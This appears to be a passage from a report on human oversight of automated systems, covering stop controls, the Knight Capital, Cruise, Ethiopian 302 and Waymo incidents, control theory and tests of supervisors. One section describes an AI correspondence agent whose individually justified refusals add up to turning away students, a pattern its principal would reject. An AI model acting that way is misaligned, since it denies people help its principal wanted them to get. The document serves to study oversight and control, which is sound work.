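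Cancelling Knight's unexecuted orders would not have reversed its completed trades or stopped its router from sending new orders. Cancelling can also create risk, for instance when it removes an order meant to offset shares the firm has already bought. Article 14 therefore requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disorderly trading and for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test these arrangements every year.

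Article 15 is better suited to Knight's fault because it does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Article 16 adds live monitoring by the trader and by a risk team that does not report to the trader, with alerts within five seconds.

If an alert had sounded at Knight after five seconds and someone had disconnected the router a minute later, the router would have made about 96,000 trades at its average rate. If losses had grown in proportion, Knight would have lost about $11 million instead of $460 million. An automatic limit of 1,000 trades would have stopped the router in less than a second. But a limit that low might also interrupt legitimate trading on a busy day, so a firm would have to base the limit on records of normal activity.

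A firm's own kill function may fail along with the rest of its software. Under a companion regulation for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, a firm that is technically unable to delete its orders can ask the venue to cancel them. Firms must also test a "cancel on disconnect" command, which withdraws their orders if the connection breaks.

### When the safe manoeuvre is wrong

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

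Exponent's analysis for Cruise explains why the car moved. The car's software chose its response to a collision partly by estimating where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this estimate had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the software wrongly registered a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.

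Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The car carried out a manoeuvre meant to make it safer, but in a situation nobody had designed the manoeuvre for. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

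Cruise had planned its stops carefully, ranking malfunctions in five levels. A car with a minor defect could finish its shift, while one that lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. In between, the car might return to the depot, pull over, or slow down gradually while avoiding junctions. One of these responses ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body held back the car, a wheel spun, and the mismatch between wheel speeds triggered a stop. Without it, Koopman reports, the car might have dragged her for up to thirty metres. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, but the wheel sensors helped because they did not depend on the object tracking that had failed.

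A remote supervisor could not have prevented the movement. The car set off 1.83 seconds after the impact and was already moving when Cruise's remote staff connected, within about five seconds. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them. He adds that after a collision, no car should move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. In Baum and Laux's terms, this would give the remote assistant a gate instead of a switch, so the car would stay where it is if nobody answered.

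A car that waits in the road can block traffic and emergency services, as Cruise's cars had repeatedly done. Koopman suspects that criticism of this encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road. Pulling over is usually right for a car with a flat battery, but after a collision with an unidentified object, the car should stay put when in doubt, as the Waymo car should have done at the school bus. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month because, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still.

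Asking a person helps only if that person can see the danger. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera throughout, but the car initially sent remote staff a three-second clip of just the collision. They would have needed the live side view, and even then they might have made a mistake, as Waymo's assistant did, so their answer should also have to match the car's own sensor data.

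Knight's staff and Cruise's software both took actions that would have been right if their diagnoses had been correct. Until someone has confirmed what went wrong, it is better to choose a halt that relies as little as possible on the diagnosis. At four in the afternoon, the agency's team leader can freeze the payment queue without knowing which records are wrong and still have two hours to find out. Automatically reversing all the day's decisions would be riskier because it would also cancel the correct ones.

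## Deciding when the power to stop is not enough

If the benefits agency halts its fraud system, the system makes no more wrong decisions, but people whose claims it has already held are still unpaid and the money it has overpaid is still missing. The agency also still has to decide the next day's 10,000 claims, which would take twenty clerks ten working days. Some systems' actions have effects that continue after a halt. For example, an aircraft keeps diving after the pilot switches off the autopilot that started the dive. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when an insulin pump stops or a stationary car blocks an ambulance.

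A stop-only control, which can halt a system but not steer it, is little help in these cases. The supervisor needs a corrective control, which can make the system, or the process it runs, do something specific instead. Using one usually takes more knowledge, because someone has to choose the right action as well as notice that something is wrong.

### When stopping costs more than the fault

Suppose the fraud system sometimes calculates a night's payments from last year's income records. A faulty run does €100,000 of harm, and stopping a run costs €20,000 in late payments and overtime. If p is the chance that a run is faulty, the supervisor should stop it when

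p × 100,000 > 20,000,

which means when p is above 20%. If one run in ten is faulty and nothing distinguishes the faulty ones, the supervisor should let every run go ahead and expect to lose €10,000 a run. The stop button is then worth nothing.

The same stop button can become useful if the supervisor has information about which runs are more likely to be faulty. Suppose a comparison with last month's payments marks 15% of runs as unusual, and half of these are faulty. Among the other 85%, about 3% are faulty. If the supervisor stops only the unusual runs, the average cost per run is €3,000 for stopping (15% of €20,000) plus €2,500 for the remaining faults. The expected loss per run falls from €10,000 to €5,500.

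On the last working day before rents are due, however, stopping a run might cost €120,000. This is more than a faulty run costs, so the supervisor should let the run go ahead even when certain that it is faulty. No comparison, explanation or alarm can make stopping worthwhile, but staff may be able to correct the run instead. If they can reload the records and recalculate the payments in time to remove the harm, at a cost of €5,000 per run, correcting every run is better than correcting none. Correcting only the unusual runs reduces the expected loss further, to €3,250.

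Corrections can also do harm. Suppose the recalculation overwrites amounts that clerks have adjusted by hand, which does €30,000 of harm whenever the original run was sound. Recalculating every run would then cost €32,000 on average, much more than doing nothing. Recalculating only the unusual runs would cost €5,500. The supervisor now has a stronger power but needs the comparison to use it safely.

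### Blocking and forcing

In the control theory of Ramadge and Wonham, a supervisor can only block events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds events that a supervisor can force. A forced event pre-empts every other event possible at that moment, including events that nobody can block.

The power to force an event is separate from the power to block it. A pedestrian has both powers over crossing a road, since they can hurry in front of a slow car or stay on the pavement. Someone can make a plane land within fifteen minutes, but nobody can keep it from landing eventually.

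Forcing helps when an uncontrollable event is about to do harm. Suppose the fraud system holds an honest claim and the claimant's rent is due soon, a date nobody can block. With blocking alone, the agency can protect the claimant only by preventing the hold, which would also release the fraudulent claims. If a clerk can force an emergency payment before the rent is due, the agency can allow the hold and still prevent the eviction.

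Reniers and Cai state the condition exactly. As before, K is the set of acceptable histories and L the set of possible ones. K is "forcibly controllable" if at least one of these holds after every history s in K:

1. Every uncontrollable event u that can happen next is acceptable (su ∈ L ⇒ su ∈ K).
2. Some forcible event f is acceptable (sf ∈ K), and no event that the supervisor cannot force is acceptable.

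Part 2 restricts the alternatives because forcing one event excludes all the others. If the agency also wanted to allow an event that it could not force, such as the claimant withdrawing the claim, it could not enforce K exactly. It could still keep claimants safe by forcing the payment, but this would rule out the withdrawal, which is harmless. Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor who sees every event, and can both block and force events, can enforce K exactly if and only if K meets this condition.

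Supervisors seldom see every event, so Tong and Cai ask what a supervisor can achieve by forcing alone when some events are hidden. For each observation, the supervisor must choose one set of forced events, F, that works after every acceptable history that produces that observation. If any event in F can happen next, the acceptable next events must be exactly the events in F that can happen next. If none can, every possible next event must be acceptable. Tong and Cai call this condition "forcing consistency" and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for exact enforcement. It has the same role for forcing that observability has for blocking.

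Suppose a clerk cannot tell whether the system calculated a payment from last year's records or this year's, but can force it to pay last month's amount. Doing so prevents a wrong payment if the system used the old records, but if it used the current ones, a claimant whose benefit should have gone up has to wait for the difference. If some claimants have just lost a job and cannot live on last month's amount, no single action suits everyone whose case looks the same to the clerk. Even a clerk with more power would need to see the date of the records to choose correctly.

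Tong and Cai also found that even a supervisor who sees everything may be able to enforce either of two rules alone but not both together. One rule might forbid a driverless car from waiting at a traffic light that is out, and another might forbid it from crossing without a person's confirmation. The designer can satisfy the first rule by making the car cross and the second by making it wait. If nobody answers the car's request for confirmation, no action satisfies both.

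The theory assumes that a forced event will occur, and occur first. In practice, a command may arrive too late, or the person giving it may lack the physical means to carry it out.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, had crashed less than five months earlier. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems to be pitched up too steeply. MCAS does this by turning, or trimming, the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots can also trim it, with electric switches or a hand-cranked wheel.

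After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about nose-down movements that the pilots had not commanded, and Ethiopian Airlines added it to its manual. The remedy was a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor from its commands, and the pilots of flight 302 used them. The table is based on the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower stabiliser setting pushes the nose further down.

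| Time | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First automatic nose-down command | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots trim up electrically | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Second automatic command | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots trim up electrically | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Third automatic command has no effect | 2.3 |
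| 05:41:46 | First officer tries to trim by hand, without success | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | Pilots trim up electrically, twice and briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Last automatic command | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The cutout prevented the third automatic command from moving the stabiliser. But it left the stabiliser at 2.3, half its setting before MCAS intervened, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to hold the nose up. According to the French air accident investigators, the BEA, the captain had already pulled with more than 90 pounds (about 41 kilograms) of force during the first automatic command.

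The cutout also took away the pilots' best means of correction. Either of its two switches disconnects the pilots' electric trim along with the automatic commands. That left them only the hand-operated wheel, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the wheel became harder to turn as the aircraft sped up. The cockpit recording suggests that both pilots strained to move the wheel and could not, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

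By 05:42:54 both pilots had named the faulty sensor. They had a good idea of what was wrong but no working way to correct it. The electric trim moved the stabiliser again at 05:43:11, so the motor must have been reconnected. That also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser, because the pilots could not disconnect MCAS without disconnecting the motor. The nose dropped to 40 degrees below the horizon, and they could not raise it.

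Investigators disagree about how much the pilots could have done. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that the BEA faults them for using too little electric trim after the nose-down commands and for not reducing thrust, which together made the forces on the column and the wheel unmanageable. Ethiopia's final report, as quoted by AeroInside, blames Boeing for not giving crews procedures for MCAS and for not answering the airline's safety questions. Both criticisms can be true. The pilots needed to correct the stabiliser before cutting off the motor, but 35 seconds passed between the first command and the cutout, during which they faced a stall warning and conflicting speed readings.

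A switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have let the pilots stop MCAS and keep using the trim motor. A designer who adds a stop should therefore check which corrective controls it disables and whether the manual alternative works in the conditions that would lead someone to use it. A manual trim wheel that turns easily at normal speed and trim may be useless when the aircraft is fast and badly out of trim.

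### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

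Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests began to rise far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The total includes waits in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an answer. Some cars stopped more than once, so SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, is wrong to describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars in its summary of a March 2026 hearing. SFCTA also reports there that people had to retrieve cars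 in at least 63 cases.

Each stationary car was in something like a safe state, but together the cars obstructed people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city says its records undercount the problems because staff gave priority to the emergency.

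The rise in requests does not explain everything, because a Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the requests surged. But Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert who analysed the Cruise accident, told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars pointed to an "operational management failure" and did not appear to result from a software fault.

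In Baum and Laux's terms, the remote assistants were a gate, because a car that requested confirmation stayed where it was until someone answered. This rule is sensible for one car at a confusing junction, but it fails when hundreds of cars need confirmation for the same reason at the same time.

Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not should not meet the industry's standard for a safe fallback. He also noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to decide which car moves first, and a company that handles each request separately may have nobody who can see the whole jam.

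### How many cars can one assistant help?

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants answer questions that the cars send but do not watch the cars continuously, and the cars can reject their advice.

Whether 70 remote staff are enough depends on how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven American operators of driverless vehicles for its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to say how often remote staff intervene. SFCTA reports that Waymo also would not give its ratio of remote staff to cars at the March hearing, although it had published the number of each two weeks earlier.

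The Markey report also found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. The average one-way delay in sending information ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, and no federal standard limits it. Waymo's average was 150 milliseconds for its American assistants and 250 for those abroad. A tenth of a second matters a great deal when a remote person is driving the car, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles per hour, but much less when the car is stationary and waiting for advice, because the wait for a free assistant can be thousands of times longer.

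That time can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented rates, that 70 assistants each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. On a normal day 100 requests arrive each minute and almost nobody waits. Then a power cut affects all 3,000 cars, and each asks for help once every twelve minutes, or 250 requests a minute in total. The queue grows by 110 requests a minute. After ten minutes it contains 1,100 requests, and a car joining it then will wait nearly eight minutes (1,100 ÷ 140).

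This is a simplification, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The real queue would grow more slowly and level off with about 1,320 cars, or 44% of the fleet, standing still. At that point, the 1,680 cars still moving would send only as many requests as the staff could answer.

A queue also takes time to clear after its cause has ended. If requests fell back to 100 a minute when 1,100 were waiting, the staff would need almost half an hour to clear the backlog. This may partly explain why San Francisco received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

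Twice as many assistants could answer 280 requests a minute, so no lasting queue would form. Halving the requests would work equally well and might be cheaper. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can mark a whole area as having no power so that its cars send fewer requests.

Marking an area replaces hundreds of small human judgments with a single large one. This saves time, but if that judgment is wrong, every car in the area acts on it. It also removes a human check at each junction. That check can fail, as it did with the Austin school bus, a case the Markey report cites against the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But with fewer checks, the cars rely more on their own assessment of each junction, so Waymo should be able to show how often they misjudge dark signals when nobody confirms their decision.

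Resources other than remote staff can also run out. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the head of the emergency management department objected to city responders serving as "default roadside assistance". An operator should plan for the worst hour it can reasonably foresee, including the calls to its hotline and the crews needed to collect its cars. It also has to plan for a loss of mobile networks, when no number of remote assistants would help.

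### What to add to a stop

The table compares seven additions. All of them can work without access to the system's internal state, but they demand different kinds of knowledge.

| Addition | Example | What someone has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or spending limit | An agent may spend €200 an hour | What normal work requires and how much loss is tolerable | Harm can build up below the limit |
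| Delayed execution | Payments wait two hours before they leave | Which sign of a fault will appear during the delay | Correct outputs wait too |
| Fallback service | The agency pays last month's amount | That the main system may be faulty, and whom the fallback would harm | It serves some people badly |
| Handover | Clerks decide urgent claims by hand | The current state of the work and how to do it | People may lack time, practice or strength |
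| Reversal | The agent restores deleted files | What the system did, and what things were like before | Some effects are permanent |
| Correction | A clerk replaces a wrong amount | What is wrong and what would be right | A mistaken correction adds harm |
| Plan review | A user approves an agent's plan before it starts | What the plan would do and what it leaves out | The agent may meet something the plan did not foresee |

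Limits are the easiest addition to the power to stop when the supervisor doesn't understand a fault, because they apply whatever its cause. The greatest possible loss is the limit multiplied by the time until someone intervenes. If an agent can spend €200 an hour and a person checks its account every four hours, it can lose at most €800 between checks. This calculation works only if the limit covers every way the agent can do harm. A spending limit doesn't prevent the agent from sending a rude letter to a claimant, and a limit per account fails if the agent can open more accounts.

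A delay is useful only if someone receives and reviews new information during it. Holding payments for two hours helps if a comparison with last month's totals arrives within one hour and a person with authority looks at it. It does not help against forged documents that would look just as convincing the next day. The length of the delay should also depend on the harm that waiting could do. A claimant can usually wait two hours for a routine payment, but someone facing eviction that afternoon may not be able to.

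A fallback service lets the supervisor stop the main system without cutting people off. It works best if it is simple and independent of whatever might have failed. A benefits agency, for example, could repeat last month's payments. This requires only a copy of those payments, so it would still work if the income records were wrong. New claimants have no earlier payment to repeat, so the agency needs a separate arrangement for them, such as a small advance that any clerk can approve.

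Handing control to people is often the most demanding fallback because, as Bainbridge described, they must take over suddenly and their skills have faded. It also requires enough people. Twenty clerks could handle 500 urgent claims in half a day, if someone has already decided how to recognise an urgent claim.

Reversal and correction depend on good records. To reverse a day's decisions, the agency needs to know which ones the system made, what each claim looked like beforehand, and whom it has informed since. To correct them, it also needs to know the right answers, which takes knowledge of the task more than of the machine. A clerk may be able to tell from the documents in a file that a hold was wrong, and can then release it without learning why the system imposed it. A pilot could likewise see that the nose was too low without knowing about MCAS.

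Supervisors also have to use these controls in the right order. The agency can freeze its payment queue first and correct the amounts once it understands the fault. On flight 302, stopping first was dangerous because it disabled the motor needed for the correction. The procedure for each stop should therefore state what to do before it as well as after it.

### Setting limits before an agent acts

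To review a software agent's plan, a person needs to know what each step would change and which steps are irreversible. But an agent that works for a week will meet situations the plan did not mention, and many small decisions can add up to something the reviewer would never have approved.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over the week, though, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object to that pattern but could not see it in any single refusal. Reviewing every message would prevent this, but it would also defeat the purpose of having the agent.

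Their remedy is for the person in charge to write down, before the agent starts, the terms on which it works. They call this document a "normative agenda", and it has four kinds of content. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent to collect missing documents from claimants:

- **Purposes:** complete each file before the payment date.
- **Boundaries:** write to claimants and employers, but never change bank details.
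- **Considerations:** people who are ill or who write in a second language may need more time.
- **Escalation triggers:** pass the case to a clerk if a claimant mentions eviction or leaves two letters unanswered.

The agent works within these terms, and afterwards someone inspects what it did, looks for patterns across many cases, and revises the terms. If the agent sent most of its final warnings to people who are ill, the agency learns that its third point was too vague. Approving individual actions is only a small part of this kind of oversight. Baum and colleagues see such oversight as a complement to live intervention, since the escalation triggers determine when a person steps in.

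The person who writes the terms needs to know the organisation's purposes and obligations and have some idea of what might go wrong, but does not have to foresee every case, because inspection is supposed to reveal what the first version missed. For this to work, the system must be able to take in the terms as reasons that can have exceptions, keep records that a person can check against those terms, and apply revisions quickly. Baum and colleagues call these requirements articulability, inspectability and modifiability. They hold that an organisation that needs this kind of oversight should postpone deployment if current technology cannot meet the requirements.

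Baum and colleagues make a philosophical case and do not test whether people can write good terms or whether agents follow them. One discouraging result comes from Yan's experiment, in which people who wrote their own rules for an assistant did worse than people who approved each action. But the rule-writers had only one simulated day and no chance to revise their rules after seeing the results, and revision is the step Baum and colleagues rely on most. They also cite research in which language models handled tidy ethical examples well but had trouble picking out the morally relevant details in a cluttered situation. An agent with this weakness might follow the agency's third point whenever a claimant writes "I am ill" but miss it when the same fact appears halfway through a long letter about something else.

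Inspection also comes too late for the first people affected. An agency could accept this for a reminder that arrives a few days early, since it can apologise and change the terms, but not for a change of bank details that sends someone's rent to a thief. The terms should therefore rule out any action whose first failure would do unacceptable harm, and the agency should enforce that rule outside the agent, by withholding the password the agent would need.

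## Testing whether the supervision works

An organisation needs to measure what share of serious errors its supervisors catch, because they may miss most of them even if it has installed alarms, a stop button and written terms for its software agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Nobody knows how much protection those people provide unless someone evaluates them too.

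### Four measures

An assessor needs both the detection rate and the false intervention rate. The detection rate is the share of failures that the supervisor notices and acts on in time. The false intervention rate is the share of correct outputs that the supervisor blocks or changes. Time to halt runs from the first outward sign of a fault until its effects stop, including any delay before someone notices it. A fourth measure compares the harm done with the supervisor to the harm done without one.

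Suppose the benefits agency's clerks release 24 of the day's 60 wrongful holds and 12 of the 240 correct ones. Their detection rate is 40% and their false intervention rate is 5%. If a wrongful hold does €300 of harm and paying a fraudulent claim does €400, the system's holds would do €18,000 of harm a day without the clerks (60 × 300) and €15,600 with them (36 × 300 + 12 × 400). The review would reduce harm by €2,400 a day, which is more than the €1,500 the six clerks would cost at €250 each. But if the false intervention rate doubled to 10%, the harm would rise to €20,400, and the agency would do better without review.

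The agency can make this comparison while the clerks keep working. It can store the system's original output with the clerk's decision in each case, investigate a random sample of cases to establish the right answers, and add up the harm that the system's outputs and the clerks' decisions would each have done.

Testing the system alone cannot replace these measures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points without human help. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

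### What an override rate can show

An override rate alone does not show whether supervisors catch a system's errors, though organisations are tempted to rely on it because it is easy to collect. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, officers who caught every error and overrode nothing else would produce this figure, but so would officers who overrode one case in twenty at random and caught only about 5% of the errors.

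The override rate is more useful if the agency also knows how often the system is wrong, because clerks cannot correct more errors than the number of holds they override. If one hold in five is wrong and clerks release only one in fifty, they catch at most 10% of the wrongful holds. They may catch none, since every hold they release could have been correct.

### Planting known errors

Measuring detection with planted errors is much cheaper than using real ones, which auditors first have to find. An audit of 500 held claims would turn up about 100 wrongful holds. Among paid claims, where about one in 240 is wrong, auditors would have to investigate about 24,000 files to find as many errors.

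The agency can take errors from past cases, change the personal details, and add the files to the clerks' queues at random times. A block outside the fraud system must prevent planted files from affecting a real person's money. The clerks should know that the agency plants errors, but not when. Airports use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff screen and shows them immediately whether they missed one.

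The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, recommends regular tests of this kind if they do not impair the operators' work or affect individuals. It also recommends recording how accurately and quickly operators respond.

Planting too many errors makes the test unrealistic. About ten of the fifty held claims a clerk reads each day are already wrongful holds, so one more changes little. With one planted error per clerk per day, six clerks would produce 100 results in 17 working days. But a clerk who reads fifty paid claims a day gets a real error only about once a week. One planted error a day would make errors six times as common and probably make the clerk more alert than usual. The agency should plant far fewer errors among paid claims and accept a longer test.

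The planted errors should also include some that leave no sign in the file. Clerks will miss these, as they do in ordinary work, so leaving them out would inflate the detection rate.

### A result of 14 out of 100

Suppose the clerks catch 14 of 100 planted serious errors, close to the rate at which testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's study of permission prompts. The usual approximation for the uncertainty in such a result is

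1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

which gives a range of 7% to 21%. A more exact method puts the true detection rate between about 8% and 22%, with 95% confidence.

If the system makes 100 serious errors a year, the clerks would therefore stop about 14 and let about 86 through, with a range of 78 to 92 let through. More testing would narrow that range, but it is very unlikely to show that the clerks catch most errors.

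This range accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose the clerks caught 12 of 20 obvious errors and 2 of 80 subtle ones. If nine in ten real errors are subtle, the detection rate in ordinary work is only about 8% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2.5%).

Even five reviewers working independently would together catch only 53% of errors, so adding reviewers would be less useful than finding out why the clerks missed the other 86. If the file contained no sign of the error, the agency needs a new source of information. If the sign was there but the clerk never opened the document, the display or the workload may be the cause. If the clerk noticed the error but let it stand, the agency should ask what the clerk expected to happen after an override.

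Small tests can also give too much confidence that supervision works. Clerks who catch 18 of 20 planted errors have a true catch rate between about 70% and 97%. Catching 90 of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%.

### Unannounced stop drills

A stop drill tests whether people can halt the system before harm occurs. The agency might feed last year's income records into a test copy of the system at 4:00 p.m. and wait for someone to react. A clerk might notice the error at 4:20, the team leader might decide to stop the payments at 4:45, and the bank might confirm a hold on a dummy payment file at 5:30. The stop would then have taken 90 minutes and finished half an hour before the payments were due to leave at 6:00.

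The drill should continue until an observer has confirmed outside the system, in this case at the bank, that the stop took effect, since a screen that reads "stopped" is not enough. The bank and anyone else who might act on a false alarm need to know about the drill in advance, but the supervisors should not.

The agency should repeat the drill when the team leader is on leave, during a night shift, and with the usual login service switched off. It should compare the slowest result with the time available, because an average can hide the one time nobody had authority to act. Even ten successful drills in a row don't rule out a stop that fails about one time in four, since such a stop would still pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

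### Cases without the system, and samples of logs

The EDPS also recommends periodically testing operators without the system's help. These tests show how much the score influences the clerks, and they provide a baseline for judging how well the clerks and the system work together. If clerks working alone do less harm than clerks using the system, the agency has no safety reason to use it. If their unaided decisions get worse from year to year, they are losing the skill they would need if the system were halted.

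An assessor can sample the logs to see what happens when nobody is running a test. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of the logs as an example, and says that samples should include both favourable and unfavourable decisions. A fixed percentage can produce too many files to review or too few to detect errors. For the benefits agency, 10% is 1,000 files a day, which would occupy twenty clerks. For an office that makes 100 decisions a month, it is ten files, and even if one decision in ten is wrong, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains no errors. The assessor should choose the number of files based on the precision needed.

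The EDPS report warns that people whose cases are not sampled may never learn that something went wrong. It recommends closer scrutiny of high-risk cases and those where the system has low confidence. The agency should keep these extra cases separate from its random sample when it calculates error rates. It also needs an appeal procedure that claimants can easily use, because they may know about errors that aren't in any log.

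### Conditions to verify

Some conditions make good results unlikely, and an assessor can check for them in a few days. The table draws on a checklist that the EDPS wrote for EU institutions to assess themselves. The EDPS does not offer it as a formal test of compliance. The last column adds examples from the agency.

| Condition | Evidence to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | A maximum workload per shift, and no other duties during review | Clerks close 150 files a day, just over three minutes each |
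| Training | Exercises based on known failures, with a fresh look at the procedure after each update | Staff learn which buttons to press but never see a wrong score |
| Authority to stop | A written power to halt the whole system without reprisal | Clerks have to justify overrides but not acceptances |
| Independent second review | Two people judge high-impact cases separately, with a rule for settling disagreements | The reviewers have never disagreed |

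Staff can have formal authority over an automated system but little ability to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS report they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but many staff issued them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. To discover this kind of pressure, an assessor has to interview staff without their managers present and compare the rules with the logs.

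Meeting these conditions does not justify using a poor system. The EDPS states in its checklist that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design. Such a system should not go into production until someone has dealt with the risks.

The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent", and whether reversals are frequent depends on which decisions are counted. Clerks ought to reverse only 60 of the fraud system's 10,000 daily decisions, or 0.6%. But those 60 are a fifth of its holds, and a hold can cause someone to lose their home. Judged by its holds, the system is not ready to hold payments automatically. The agency could instead let it recommend cases for investigation while the payments continue.

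### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

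The researchers used these results to train two versions of an AI for each task. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" version used neither characteristic.

Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did. The researchers told those with an AI which version they had, and warned users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

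The warning did not make people more selective. Professionals followed the generic version as often as the fair one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans on average. The fair version reduced the preference for women, while the generic version shifted choices towards men and against Italians. According to the report's summary, the generic version introduced a bias against women, but the detailed analysis found this reversal mainly among male professionals.

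The professionals overrode the AI very often but did not cancel its bias. On average, they did not choose better applicants either.

| Task | No AI | With fair AI | With generic AI | Following fair AI every time | Following generic AI every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

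The professionals' unaided choices were no better than picking applicants at random. However, the advantage of following the AI is probably exaggerated, since the researchers had no separate set of applicants on which to test the models, as they acknowledge in the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

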